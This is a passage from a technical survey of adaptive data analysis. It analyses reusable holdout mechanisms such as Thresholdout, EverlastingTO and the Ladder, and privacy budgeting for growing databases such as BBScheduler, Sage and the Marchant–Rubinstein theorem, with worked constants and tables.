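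The cost guarantee for adaptive users fails above p = 1/2. Dividing the next purchase by the budget shows that the price of a caught query is proportional to N_t^(2p−1)·L_t. For p below 1/2, this price eventually falls, so it has a maximum. At p = 1/2 or more, it rises without limit, so someone who arrives late enough can pay more than any fixed amount for a single caught query. The proof, however, begins with the claim that prices never rise, so that B queries cost most when they are the first B on the server. The theorem's range for p, which extends to 2/3, is therefore too wide.

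### A slip in the constants

The printed budget uses K = 8·9984². Thresholdout's square-root bound requires

N_t ≥ 9984·ln(4M_t/β_t)·√(32·B_t·L_t)/τ².

With the scheduled cap, the logarithm equals 2·N_t^p. With the printed budget, the square root equals 2τ²·N_t^(1−p)/9984. The condition then becomes N_t ≥ 4N_t, which no sample satisfies. To repair this, the organiser has to make the budget sixteen times smaller, with K = 128·9984², but the growth rates stay the same.

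Part of the discrepancy seems to come from a constant carried over from the original analysis. 9984 is 104 × 96, and the 96 matches the noise scale τ/(96·ln(4m/β)) that Dwork and colleagues used for m queries. Woodworth and colleagues double that noise scale, replacing the 96 with 48, so 104 × 48 = 4992 is enough. With this constant, a budget four times smaller than the printed one satisfies the bound. The proofs use τ⁴, but one listing of the algorithm prints τ^(1/4), which would make the budget 5,600 times too large at τ = 0.1.

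### The first purchase

Thresholdout needs a budget of at least one, and this determines the size of the first samples. At τ = 0.1, β = 0.05 and p = 1/4, L_0 is 15.2, and a budget of one requires

n^1.5 ≥ K·L_0/τ⁴.

With the printed K, n is about 2.5 billion. The organiser would have to buy about five billion labelled examples before the first query, and the server could catch one query before it had to buy more. At the same tolerance and failure probability, Everlasting Validation starts with 9,135 examples in each sample.

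Thresholdout's other bound, 768·B·ln(4M/β)/τ², is linear in the budget and requires far fewer examples when the budget is this small. With the scheduled cap and a budget of one, it becomes n ≥ 1536·n^p/τ².

| Bound used for round 0 | Examples in each of S and T | Price of the one caught query |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root, K as printed | 2.45 billion | 13 billion |
| Square-root, K corrected | 15.6 billion | 85 billion |
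| Square-root, corrected with 4992 | 6.2 billion | 34 billion |
| Linear | 8.2 million | 45 million |

The linear bound also shows that the printed schedule is valid at first, despite the slip. With 2.45 billion examples in each sample, the bound allows about 70 caught queries, so a budget of one is safe. But the printed budget grows faster than the linear bound allows, and from round 7 on it satisfies neither bound.

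The linear figure is still larger than any organiser needs, because the scheduled cap on queries is so high that nobody will ever reach it. In the printed version, round 0 can answer more than 10^190 queries, and a query that passes costs practically nothing, so only caught queries can end the round. If the organiser instead limits the round to a trillion queries, the linear bound requires about 2.5 million examples in each sample, a thousandth of the printed figure.

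A newer transfer theorem would help less than this. Jung and colleagues' version reduces the 13ε behind the square-root bound to about ε, plus some small terms. Even if the organiser gained the full factor of 13, the 6.2 billion in the table would fall only to about 200 million.

### What the price ceiling is worth

EverlastingTO removes two weaknesses of Everlasting Validation. First, the largest possible penalty in Everlasting Validation triples every round, while in EverlastingTO no query can cost more than the posted price for a query caught overfitting. Second, Everlasting Validation limits costs only for an autonomous user. When p is below 1/2, EverlastingTO's limit on the total cost of B queries holds with certainty for any user, including one who has read everyone else's scores.

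Knowing the largest possible bill in advance would matter most to an entrant who wants to submit a model that builds on published results. The entrant can decide whether the answer is worth that much, and an organiser can ask for a deposit of that size. Queries may also be caught overfitting more often in EverlastingTO. Thresholdout returns averages on S without noise, so the majority-vote attack first produces a caught query after about 5.6·τ²·N_t submissions, a number that grows in proportion to the sample size instead of nearly with its square. From then on, a developer who has learned how to overfit S can be caught again with every query, but is still charged only that query's share each time.

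The ceiling is too high to be useful as it stands. In the earlier leaderboard example, the entrant who combined published classifiers owed Everlasting Validation about 141,000 examples. The printed version of EverlastingTO would charge 13 billion for a caught query in round 0, more than 90,000 times as much. Everlasting Validation's largest penalty first exceeds 13 billion in round 12, when each of its samples has almost five billion examples.

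Data splitting also has a known price for every query, and at the same settings the price of the ten-thousandth is 1,130 examples. At p = 1/4, the price of a caught query in EverlastingTO falls roughly like 1/√N_t and drops below the price of splitting only after more than 10^20 caught queries. So EverlastingTO has an advantage only for the queries that pass, whose price is almost zero.

An organiser could also combine low prices for queries that pass with a price ceiling by using SparseValidate, with a fresh sample for each correction. For a million queries with 100 caught, it needs about 860,000 examples at these settings. If every round were e times as large as the last, and the caught queries split the price of the next round equally, each would be charged about 23,000 examples, by a rough estimate. The total number of examples grows in proportion to the number of caught queries, so EverlastingTO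 would need fewer if that number were astronomically large, but at any realistic number the simpler SparseValidate needs far fewer.

Guess and Check, a method from Rogers and colleagues, responds to failed guesses by reducing precision instead of using new data. It is a relative of Thresholdout in which each query comes with a guessed answer and a guessed margin of error. If the hidden data confirm that the margin is wide enough, the server releases the guess unchanged. Otherwise, it returns a rounded answer from the hidden data for which the guessed margin is valid, and it widens the margins for future guesses. Nobody has to pay for new examples, but one user's bad guesses make later answers less precise for everybody, so a service that promises a fixed tolerance can't let this continue for long.

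A recent result makes a price ceiling possible without any check for overfitting. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that M adaptive queries need only about √M/τ + 1/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. This closes the gap to the lower bound, a problem that Lyu and Talwar had called an important open question. The proof has been verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

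Suppose each round ran this mechanism on N_t examples, answered about τ²·N_t² queries and charged every query the same share of the next purchase. The price per query would then be of order 1/(τ²·N_t), again up to logarithms, and would fall from round to round. A user would pay at most about √M/τ + 1/τ² for M queries, however the user chose them. This is a better rate for adaptive users than EverlastingTO achieves at any p, and they would not risk a penalty. But the server would charge everybody as if they were adaptive, so a non-adaptive user's cost would also grow with √M instead of a power of ln M.

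## Spreading a privacy budget over data that keep accumulating

Everlasting Validation and EverlastingTO stop using a sample when its round ends, so no example has to support an unlimited number of answers. If an organiser keeps every example instead, the oldest examples contribute to every later answer, and each answer adds to their privacy loss. Their total privacy loss stays finite only if later answers add less and less to it. That would normally require more and more noise, but growth in the dataset can offset this, because one example has less effect on an average over more data.

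In *Differential Privacy for Growing Databases*, Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018) worked out schedules that keep this balance indefinitely. They were considering databases of personal records, such as health or location data, where new records arrive without anyone having to pay for them and protecting privacy is a goal in itself.

### Rerunning a private algorithm as the database grows

BBScheduler, short for "black box scheduler", takes a private algorithm designed for a fixed database and reruns it at intervals:

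1. The database starts with n entries. BBScheduler runs the private algorithm on all of them and publishes the output.
2. It answers every query from that output until the database has grown by a factor of 1 + γ.
3. It then reruns the algorithm on everything collected so far, with a new privacy parameter and a new failure probability, and returns to step 2.

One suitable algorithm is SmallDB, by Blum, Ligett and Roth. It takes a fixed list of k possible queries and publishes a small artificial dataset whose averages are close to the real ones for every query on the list. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, anyone can then read as many averages as they like from the artificial dataset without further loss of privacy. BBScheduler therefore uses privacy budget each time it runs the algorithm, but not when it answers queries from the list.

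Run i, counted from zero, uses the parameters

ε_i = γ²·(i+1)·ε / (1+γ)^(i+2) and β_i = (β/(1+β))^(i+1).

Both have finite sums. For any x between 0 and 1, the series x + 2x² + 3x³ + … equals x/(1−x)². With x = 1/(1+γ), this is (1+γ)/γ². Since ε_i is γ²ε/(1+γ) times the matching term of the series, the ε_i add up to exactly ε. The β_i form a geometric series with ratio r = β/(1+β), and r/(1−r) = β. (The last line of the printed proof substitutes a different formula for β_i, apparently by mistake, but the total is still at most β.)

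To see why the answers stay accurate, suppose that the private algorithm's error on N entries is at most

g·(ln(1/β)/(εN))^p,

where g and p depend on the algorithm. At run i the database has N_i = (1+γ)^i·n entries, so

ε_i·N_i = (i+1)·γ²εn/(1+γ)² and ln(1/β_i) = (i+1)·ln((1+β)/β).

Both grow in proportion to i + 1, so that factor cancels in the ratio of the second to the first. Every run therefore has the same error bound, even though each has a stricter failure probability than the last and the privacy parameter eventually shrinks towards zero.

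Between runs the published output is slightly out of date. Entries that have arrived since the last run make up at most γ/(1+γ) of the database, so they can move an average by at most that much. The total error is at most the error of the last run plus this change.

### The schedule for growth steps of 10%

With γ = 0.1, BBScheduler reruns the algorithm each time the database has grown by 10%.

| Run | Entries in the database | Share of ε for this run | Share of ε used so far |
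|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | n | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 2nd | 1.1n | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 10th | 2.4n | 3.5% | 26% |
| 11th | 2.6n | 3.5% | 30% |
| 20th | 6.1n | 2.7% | 58% |
| 50th | 107n | 0.39% | 95% |
| 100th | 12,500n | 0.007% | 99.9% |

The share rises at first because ln(1/β_i) doubles from the first run to the second while the database grows by only 10%, so the second run needs a budget 1.82 times as large. The logarithm's percentage growth shrinks with each run. From the tenth run to the eleventh it is exactly 10%, the same as the database's, so the two runs get equal shares. After that, the growth of the database outweighs the stricter failure probability, and the share falls. For other values of γ, the peak comes near run number 1/γ.

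Only the first n entries use their whole budget. An entry that arrives after the 50th run is used only in later runs, which together account for less than 5% of ε, so BBScheduler leaves the rest of that entry's budget unused.

### What endless reruns cost in accuracy

A smaller γ keeps the output more up to date but divides the budget among more runs. Each run is only as accurate as a single run with the whole budget on a database smaller by a factor of about (1+γ)²/γ², which is 121 for γ = 0.1. BBScheduler chooses γ to balance the error from outdated output against the error from splitting the budget, so an error that shrinks like (1/n)^p on a fixed database shrinks only like (1/n)^(p/(2p+1)) on a growing one, where n is the starting size. For SmallDB the exponent drops from 1/3 to 1/5, so halving the error takes 32 times as much initial data instead of eight times. If the organiser accepts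 a small nonzero δ, the exponent is 2/9.

Suppose that each entry has 20 yes-or-no attributes, the list contains a million queries, ε is 1 and β is 0.05. BBScheduler's rule sets γ to 0.1 if the database starts with about 3.7 billion entries. The bound on the error is then about 20 percentage points, of which 10.7 come from SmallDB and 9.1 from entries that have arrived since the last run. A single run of SmallDB that used the whole budget would have an error of at most about two points on the same data.

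Some of this loss comes from the choice of β_i, which shrinks geometrically. The same choice made fees unnecessarily high in the quality-preserving database, and a polynomial schedule helps here too. (This variant is not in the paper.) With

β_i = 6β/(π²·(i+1)²),

ln(1/β_i) grows only like 2·ln(i+1). To keep the error constant, ε_i has to be proportional to ln(1/β_i)/(1+γ)^i, and for small γ these terms add up to something of order ln(1/γ)/γ instead of 1/γ². Rebalancing γ gives an exponent of p/(p+1), up to logarithmic factors, which is 1/4 for SmallDB. In the example above, even without changing γ, SmallDB's part of the error falls from 10.7 points to 6.5.

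### Using new data immediately

BBImprover, also from Cummings and colleagues, reruns the private algorithm after every new entry. At size t it uses a privacy parameter proportional to ε/t^(1/2+c), for a small positive constant c, and a failure probability of β/(2t²). The sum of the privacy parameters is infinite, but the square-root form of composition only requires the sum of their squares to be finite. The product of the privacy parameter and the database size grows almost like √t, so answers become more accurate as data arrive, with an error that falls roughly like t^(−p/2). The frequent reruns make BBImprover less accurate at first, and Cummings and colleagues advise using it if the database will grow well beyond n² entries. For SmallDB, the exponents alone suggest that n^(4/3) entries are enough, which is 100 million for a database that starts with a million.

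The third algorithm in the paper extends *private multiplicative weights*, a method by Hardt and Rothblum, and does not rerun anything. The server maintains a public histogram, which is a current estimate of how common each possible data point is. If the histogram's answer to a query is close to the true average over the database, the server returns that answer. Otherwise the query is "hard", and the server returns a noisy average and adjusts the histogram towards it. As in Thresholdout, only the disagreements use up much of the privacy budget.

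On a fixed database, the number of hard queries is limited. Relative entropy measures how far the histogram is from the database. It starts at no more than ln N for N possible data points, and each hard query lowers it by at least about τ²/36. With 20 yes-or-no attributes and τ = 0.1, there can be at most about 50,000 hard queries. New data can raise the entropy again, and the worst case is when the server has learned the database accurately and then receives entries of a completely different kind.

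Each time a new entry arrives, Cummings and colleagues mix the uniform distribution into the histogram with weight 1/t, where t is the database's current size. This limits the rise in entropy to about (ln N + ln t)/t per entry. Hard queries can keep occurring forever, but the privacy loss from each falls like 1/√t, so the total remains finite. The error bound has the same exponent, 1/3, as on a fixed database, and the permitted number of queries grows exponentially with √(t/n). Computing time is the obstacle, because each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the size of the histogram.

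### Accurate for the database, not for the population

All three guarantees measure an answer's error against the average over the data collected so far. They hold for any sequence of entries, even one an adversary has chosen, and don't involve a population. This isn't enough for a test set, because a server that returns plain averages has no error by this measure but still reports 79% for the majority-vote classifier, whose true accuracy is 50%.

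Privacy could supply the missing step from accuracy on the database to accuracy for the population, but only with a much smaller budget than is usual for protecting personal data. The transfer theorem of Jung and colleagues adds e^ε − 1 to the error. At ε = 1 this is 1.7, which makes the error bound useless for averages between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.05 it is only 0.05, but BBScheduler needs 20 times as many initial entries as at ε = 1 for the same accuracy on the database. Marchant and Rubinstein, whose guarantees also cover growing samples, treat accuracy on the current data and accuracy for the population as separate properties.

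SmallDB is of little use to a test set organiser. If every query comes from a list of a million drawn up without using the data, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound already cover the whole list. At a tolerance of 0.1, 875 test examples are enough, however adaptively developers choose from the list. The schedule is more useful, because it shows that a finite privacy budget can last for ever without anyone discarding data.

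### Charging only the data that an answer uses

Every run of BBScheduler reads the whole database and so adds to the privacy loss of every earlier entry. Qiu and Yi (2022), in *Differential Privacy on Dynamic Data*, point out that an older construction by Chan, Shi and Song avoids most of this added loss. It divides the data into ranges that double in length (entry 1, entries 2 and 3, entries 4 to 7, and so on) and publishes one private summary of each range. Each entry belongs to only one range, so new ranges never add to its loss.

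For the range still in progress, the construction summarises nested intervals of entries, with each entry in only a logarithmic number of them. The server answers a query about the whole database by combining the summaries of a logarithmic number of pieces. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is as small as on a fixed database, so the drop from 1/3 to 1/5 is avoidable. With private multiplicative weights as the underlying algorithm and a small nonzero δ, the error of an average falls like 1/√t. Qiu and Yi's figures imply a rate of t^(−1/6) for the black-box method of Cummings and colleagues.

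*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes Sage, a platform for companies that keep releasing machine learning models trained on streams of user data. Sage splits the stream into blocks, for instance one per day, and gives each block the same privacy budget. When a training run reads some of the blocks, Sage deducts the run's privacy loss from those blocks only. Once a block's budget is used up, no later run may read that block.

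Suppose each day's budget is ε = 1. Model A trains on days 1 to 3 and uses 0.4, model B trains on days 1 to 4 and uses 0.5, and model C trains on days 4 and 5 and uses 0.4. Days 1 to 4 have each used 0.9 of their budget, and day 5 has used 0.4. If the whole stream shared a single budget of 1, the company would have to refuse model C, because the three models use 1.3 in total. Under Sage's rules, the privacy loss for the whole stream is the largest loss of any one block, because each data point lies in one block and a run that doesn't read that block reveals nothing new about it. This holds even if developers choose blocks and budgets based on earlier results, and even if released models influence later data, as a recommendation system influences what its users click on.

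Every new block in Sage arrives with a full budget, so Sage doesn't need a convergent series like BBScheduler's. But it eventually retires old blocks, and it can run forever only if new ones arrive fast enough to replace them.

### Retrying until a quality test passes

Before Sage releases a model, it tests whether the model meets the developer's target, such as a maximum loss. The test adds Laplace noise to the total loss on the test examples and to the number of examples, then corrects both for the worst likely noise. It uses Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that gives tighter bounds when the loss is small, to calculate an upper bound on the model's expected loss on new data. If this bound meets the target, Sage accepts the model. The test accepts a model that misses the target with probability at most η, which the developer chooses.

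If the result is inconclusive, Sage trains and tests again with either twice the data or twice the privacy budget. When only the budget doubles, the successful attempt uses at most twice the smallest budget that would have worked, and all the failed attempts together use no more than the successful one. The whole search therefore uses at most four times that smallest budget.

Lécuyer and colleagues tested Sage on 37 million New York taxi rides, where models predicted how long a ride would take, and on 45 million online advertisements, where they predicted clicks. The researchers then used 100,000 separate examples to check how many accepted models missed their targets. The table gives the results for η = 0.05.

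| Test before release | Taxi rides: missed the target | Advertisements: missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with the target, with privacy noise | 37.9% | 25.2% |
| Statistical test, no correction for noise | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Sage's test | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Statistical test without privacy | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Without privacy noise, the ordinary comparison still accepted bad models in 5.1% and 8.2% of cases. Sage needs extra data mostly because of its statistical guarantee. Privacy adds little, except for linear regression on the taxi data, where it doubled the amount of data required.

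Another experiment compared adding noise once to a combined dataset with adding it separately to each block. With separate noise, validating the linear regression took ten times as much data for blocks of 500,000 rides and almost 100 times as much for blocks of 100,000. In a simulated workload with a total budget of ε = 1, Sage could handle 0.7 new models per hour and release them within a day. The two older accounting methods could handle at most one new model every two hours.

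The guarantee for the quality test is weaker than these low error rates make it look. It covers only one test, but a model may go through several. If each of six attempts has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a model, the union bound on the overall chance is 30%. Giving attempt j an error probability of 6η/(π²j²) would fix this and increase the data requirement only logarithmically. The proof also applies Bernstein's inequality as if the model were independent of the test examples. Sage lets many models reuse the same blocks, so an earlier release may have influenced the model. Privacy limits that influence, but at ε = 1 the known transfer theorems are too weak to bound it usefully.

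Sage's privacy guarantee covers a single data point, such as one taxi ride, but a person may contribute many. Lécuyer and colleagues note that each block could hold one user's data, but the company would then need a steady supply of new users.

Sage divides each new block's budget evenly among the models waiting at that moment. When it accepts a model, it divides that model's unused budget among those still waiting. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021) consider the scheduling problem unresolved in Sage. In *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, they present PrivateKube, an extension of Kubernetes, which allocates computing resources. Unlike a processor, which becomes free again when a task ends, a spent privacy budget can't be reused. PrivateKube therefore unlocks each block's budget gradually, so that early users can't take all of it, and grants each request in full or not at all. *Big Bird* (2025) applies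 similar accounting to the measurement of web advertising, with budgets for each device and period and separate limits for individual websites.

A test set organiser could use blocks to buy data in smaller batches. By the Gaussian bound from the first section, 270,000 examples are enough for 1,000 adaptive queries at a tolerance of 0.1. The organiser could divide them into ten blocks of 27,000, answer each query from the newest ten blocks, and replace the oldest block after every 100 queries. Each block would then serve at most 1,000 queries. This would still use about 270 examples per query, the same as buying a completely new test set every 1,000 queries, but each batch would be a tenth as large. The privacy accounting for such a moving window follows from Sage's theorem. The organiser would need a separate proof that the answers are accurate for the population, and would still have to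 divide the failure probability among an endless series of blocks.

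## Guarantees about the population when queries and data arrive together

An organiser who keeps every example needs a proof that answers from the growing sample stay close to the population averages. The transfer theorems from the first section don't provide one, because they assume the sample is complete before the first query. Marchant and Rubinstein extended the proof of Jung and colleagues to a sample that grows while people query it.

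The server starts with n₀ examples and finishes with n. The *growth ratio* is n/n₀. While the sample has t examples, developers may send any number of queries. The server computes each average on all t examples, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. After these queries, the next example joins the sample.

Developers use all earlier answers to choose both their queries and when each new example joins. They can even delay new examples so that the server keeps answering from an older sample. This freedom matters for a service that buys data with its fees, because the answers then influence when new examples arrive. The theorem covers any purchasing rule that depends only on the record of queries and answers, because such a rule counts as part of the developers' strategy.

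### Two gaps

Take a query q that the server answered with r when it had t examples, and write E[q] for the population average. Let P[q] be the expected average of q on the first t examples, given the complete record of queries and answers. As in the proof for a fixed sample, the error is at most the sum of two gaps:

|r − E[q]| ≤ |r − P[q]| + |P[q] − E[q]|.

The replacement sample from the first section's proof lets us bound the gap between r and P[q]. Suppose that, except with probability β₀, all answers lie within τ₀ of the sample averages. The same then holds for the replacement sample. If r and P[q] differ by more than τ₀ + c, the replacement's average differs from r by more than τ₀ with probability at least c, because the difference cannot exceed 1. Records with such a gap therefore have a total probability of at most about β₀/c.

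This step is harder when the data grow, because the record also contains later answers, which depend on examples that had not arrived when the server answered q. Marchant and Rubinstein redraw the whole sequence of n examples and then ignore all but the first t. The later examples do not affect whether r was accurate at the time.

Privacy limits the gap between P[q] and E[q]. By Bayes' rule, a record can make a particular example more likely only to the extent that the example made the record more likely, and under differential privacy that is a factor of at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. Adding the two gaps gives the theorem. For any positive c and d, all answers lie within

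τ₀ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d·n/n₀

of the population values, except with probability β₀/c + δ/d. If the sample doesn't grow, n/n₀ is 1 and this is the result of Jung and colleagues.

τ₀ may vary with t, so the server can add less noise as the sample grows. The other terms are the same at every size, however, so later answers cannot become arbitrarily precise. Marchant and Rubinstein prove similar theorems for other quantities that no single example can change much, such as the AUC, and for queries that ask which parameters minimise a loss.

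### What the growth ratio costs

On a fixed sample of n examples, the proof allows δ for each example and weights it by 1/n, the example's share of the average, so the total is δ. On a growing sample, the worst answer may come at any size between n₀ and n, so the proof weights each of the n allowances by 1/n₀, the largest possible share, and the total is δ·n/n₀.

Because δ can be tiny, this matters little for any moderate growth ratio. Keeping the last term at 0.001 with a failure probability of δ/d = 0.025 requires a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at a growth ratio of 3 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ at a ratio of 3,000. Since ε is roughly 2·√(ρ·ln(1/δ)), the smaller δ reduces the privacy budget ρ for a given ε by only 36%.

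A tighter version of the proof, which is not in the paper, reduces the term further. Example s can affect only answers the server gave when it had at least s examples, so its weight is at most 1/s. Summing the smaller of 1/n₀ and 1/s over all examples gives at most 1 + ln(n/n₀), which can replace n/n₀ in the theorem. At a growth ratio of 3,000, the factor falls from 3,000 to about 9.

### The privacy account and the filter

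Replacing one of t examples changes an average by at most 1/t, so a query costs less privacy when the sample is larger. If the server answers k_t queries at size t, the total is

ρ = Σ k_t/(2σ_t²t²),

where the sum runs over all sizes from n₀ to n. With constant noise, a query at 1.5 million examples costs a ninth of what it costs at 500,000.

Ordinary composition rules allow developers to choose queries adaptively, but they require the privacy cost of each answer to be fixed in advance. Here the cost depends on when a query arrives, which developers may not know beforehand. A *privacy filter* solves this by turning the budget into a stopping rule:

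1. The organiser fixes the budget ρ, and the server starts a running total at zero.
2. When a query arrives at size t, the server adds 1/(2σ_t²t²) to the total.
3. If the total is still within ρ, the server answers. Otherwise it stops for good.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced this idea together with the *privacy odometer*, which tracks the privacy loss so far without a budget fixed in advance and is necessarily a little less precise. The early filters had constants too large for practical use. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) constructed the filter that Marchant and Rubinstein use and showed that choosing the privacy parameters along the way barely weakens the guarantee.

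This holds because this kind of privacy bounds certain moments of the likelihood ratio between two neighbouring datasets. Whatever has happened before, each answer multiplies the bound on such a moment by at most a factor that depends on the answer's privacy parameter. Multiplying these factors corresponds to adding the parameters, so a server that stops before their sum exceeds ρ stays within the bound for ρ in every possible history.

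*f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes f-DP, a finer method of privacy accounting. When privacy losses are chosen freely, accurate f-DP bounds exist only for the special case of Gaussian differential privacy, which includes a server that adds plain Gaussian noise.

The organiser still needs an upper limit on the number of queries before choosing the noise level, because a large noise value becomes more likely with more draws. With constant noise, the budget limits the server to 2ρσ²n² queries, the same number it could answer if everybody waited until the end.

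### How many queries the theorem allows

Marchant and Rubinstein compared their bound with the alternatives at a tolerance of 0.1, with 95% probability that all answers are accurate and a growth ratio of 3. The queries arrived in equal batches at regular intervals. The number of queries allowed grew quadratically with the final sample size n under their bound, but only linearly under data splitting. Splitting can also delay an answer until enough fresh examples have arrived.

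Another alternative was to apply the static theorem to a fresh dataset for each batch. The number of queries then also grew quadratically, but more slowly. Marchant and Rubinstein's bound generally still allowed more queries, even after they tightened the static one. These comparisons are between calculated guarantees and used no real data or simulated developer.

The privacy account explains most of the differences. If M queries arrive evenly while the sample grows from n₀ to n, the sum is close to

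ρ = M/(2σ²·n₀·n).

This is the same as for M queries on a fixed sample of √(n₀·n) examples. At a growth ratio of 3, the server can therefore answer about a third as many queries as if it had all n examples from the start. Dividing the data into b equal fresh batches is worse once b exceeds about three. Each batch supports only about 1/b² as many queries as the whole dataset, so the b batches together support about 1/b as many.

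By a rough calculation from the theorem, a sample that grows from 500,000 to 1.5 million examples can support about 10,000 evenly spread adaptive queries. Splitting 1.5 million examples supports about 2,600 queries. A server that had all 1.5 million examples from the start could answer about 30,000.

The number of queries grows quadratically only if the starting sample grows too. Marchant and Rubinstein also tested what happens when n₀ stays at 500,000 and only n increases. The number of queries then grew more slowly than n, and approached linear growth as the number of batches increased. The formula above also gives linear growth in n when n₀ is fixed, because M is proportional to n₀·n. With a fixed number of batches, the first batch alone limits the total number of queries, because the server always answers it from n₀ examples. The theorem still allowed more queries than data splitting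 over the range they plotted.

They also found that smaller, more frequent batches improve the bound up to about 30 batches, and they suggest that developers query this way. Smaller batches help mainly because fewer queries arrive at the very beginning, when each adds the most privacy loss. At 30 batches, the privacy loss is within about 5% of the loss for evenly spread queries, so using more batches helps little. Developers who can wait do better by sending all their queries at the end.

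### An endless run

The number of queries can grow almost quadratically from a fixed starting size if the server answers more of them as the sample grows. (The calculations in this part are not in the paper.) With constant noise, the total privacy loss stays finite whenever the sum of k_t/t² does, where k_t is the number of queries answered when the sample has t examples. If the total number of queries grows like t², k_t is proportional to t, so the terms fall like 1/t and their sum grows without limit, though only like ln t.

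The sum is finite if the total number of queries grows slightly more slowly, for example like t^1.99 or t²/(ln t)². In the second case, the terms fall roughly like 1/(t·(ln t)²). As with BBScheduler, a finite budget then lasts for ever while the server keeps all its data. These growth rates can't be improved much, because no efficient server can answer many more than t² adaptive queries from t examples. Cohen and colleagues also start from this limit.

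A simple schedule assigns 6/(π²i²) of the budget to the i-th doubling of the sample. The table starts from 500,000 examples and uses the same noise and budget as the figure of 10,000 queries above (σ ≈ 0.008 and ρ ≈ 0.0001).

| Doubling | Sample at the end | Share of ρ | Queries answered | New examples per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 million | 61% | 4,300 | 120 |
| 2nd | 2 million | 15% | 4,300 | 230 |
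| 3rd | 4 million | 6.8% | 7,600 | 260 |
| 5th | 16 million | 2.4% | 44,000 | 180 |
| 10th | 512 million | 0.6% | 11 million | 23 |

The number of new examples per query rises at first because the share of the budget falls by three quarters from the first doubling to the second. Later the shares fall more slowly, and the growth of the sample more than offsets their decline.

### Why a finite privacy loss is not enough

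The table shows only what the privacy account permits. The accuracy theorem covers a run whose final size n the organiser fixed at the start. Each further application to a larger n would add another failure probability.

The growth-ratio term also keeps rising. In the earlier example, it used 0.001 of the 0.1 tolerance at a ratio of 3. With the same d, it would use all of it at a ratio of 300, which the sample reaches during the ninth doubling. Choosing a smaller δ at the start only postpones this, and replacing the ratio with its logarithm doesn't prevent it either.

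Constant noise also fails eventually, because the largest of M Gaussian draws is about σ·√(2·ln M), which exceeds any fixed tolerance once M is large enough. The organiser therefore has to reduce σ slowly, roughly like 1/√(ln M). Each query then uses about ln t times as much of the privacy budget, so the total number of queries has to grow a little more slowly, for example like t²/(ln t)³.

It seems possible to overcome all three obstacles by treating each doubling of the record separately. For the queries in one doubling, the organiser applies the proof to the record up to the end of that doubling. Each of these queries uses at least half the examples that exist by then, so the growth ratio never exceeds 2. A filter caps each doubling's privacy loss in advance, and the i-th doubling gets a share of the failure probability that shrinks like 1/i².

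The remaining difficulty is that δ must shrink along with those shares, so ε grows without limit for the oldest examples, although extremely slowly. But an example that arrives late is exposed only to later queries, whose privacy losses are the tail of a convergent series. The gap between P[q] and E[q] is an average over the sample, so it is enough for the average of e^ε − 1 over all examples to be small. This average stays bounded and eventually falls, because the oldest examples become a smaller part of the sample and newer ones have a smaller and smaller ε. If a full proof confirms this sketch, a server could keep all its data and go on answering adaptive queries forever at a fixed tolerance, with about t²/(ln t)³ answered by the time the sample reaches size t.

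### The problem from 2018

Marchant and Rubinstein show that privacy protects a growing sample in any finite run, even if earlier answers determine when new examples arrive. For such runs, this answers the central statistical question that Woodworth and colleagues had left open.

Their theorem doesn't directly apply to a version of Everlasting Validation that keeps its old samples, because that version adds no noise to hide what a failed check reveals about T. A server with a growing sample could buy data according to the number of queries or the fees collected, both of which can be public. It could also add noise to the check, as Thresholdout does, and count the privacy loss against the budget.

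The theorem also doesn't reproduce the low price for non-adaptive users. Every noisy answer uses up some of the privacy budget, whether or not earlier scores influenced the query, so the total number of queries stays below about t². ValidationRound can answer exponentially many non-adaptive queries from the same amount of data. If a growing server divided the examples it needs equally among queries, it would charge M non-adaptive queries a total on the order of √M examples, up to logarithmic factors, while Everlasting Validation charges on the order of ln M.

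In return, nobody would face a large penalty. Keeping the old data would enlarge Everlasting Validation's samples by less than half, so the main practical benefit is that the organiser can buy new examples a few at a time and divide their cost among the queries they make possible. In the table, each query's share is never more than a few hundred examples, whereas a single query that ends a round of Everlasting Validation can require more than 100,000.

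The bound still requires on the order of √M/τ² examples for M queries. The better rate of Gribelyuk and colleagues applies to a sample drawn before the first query. Their server repeatedly reweights that sample, so extending the rate to growing data would require a new argument.

Keeping old data also makes the service more vulnerable to changes in the population. Marchant and Rubinstein assume that every example comes from the same distribution and leave changing distributions to future work. If the population changes, a scheme that discards its samples gives accurate answers again as soon as it has bought new ones. A growing sample mixes old and new examples, so its averages may not be accurate for either population until the new examples far outnumber the old.

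## Keeping one test set and shrinking the error allowance instead

An organiser who can't get new examples can still keep a test set valid by revealing less about it. The server mostly returns decisions, such as whether a model beat the previous best, instead of a score for every model. This needs no noise or privacy budget. The proof is the counting argument behind SparseValidate. The same argument also covers a competition leaderboard, a testing system for software teams and two schemes from 2026 for AI agents that improve models on their own.

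### Counting decision histories

If a developer learns nothing about the test set except a series of decisions, and everything else that could affect their choices is fixed, such as the training data and the random numbers in the code, then each possible history of decisions leads to exactly one next model. In principle, somebody could list all these models before the organiser draws the test set. The developer can only submit models from this list, so the sample-size formula for non-adaptive queries applies, and the organiser needs ln(2N/β)/(2τ²) test examples for a list of N models. As with SparseValidate, one test set can last a long time if a yes is rare, because N then stays small.

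### The Ladder publishes only new records

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where people mainly want to know the best result so far. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η. There is no record yet, so the first classifier always sets one.
2. When a classifier arrives, the server computes its error rate on the test set.
3. If this is more than η below the current record, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new record.
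4. Otherwise the server repeats the old record.

With a step of three percentage points and a record of 12%, a classifier with an error rate of 10% gets the reply "12%". One with an error rate of 8.2% sets a new record of 9%.

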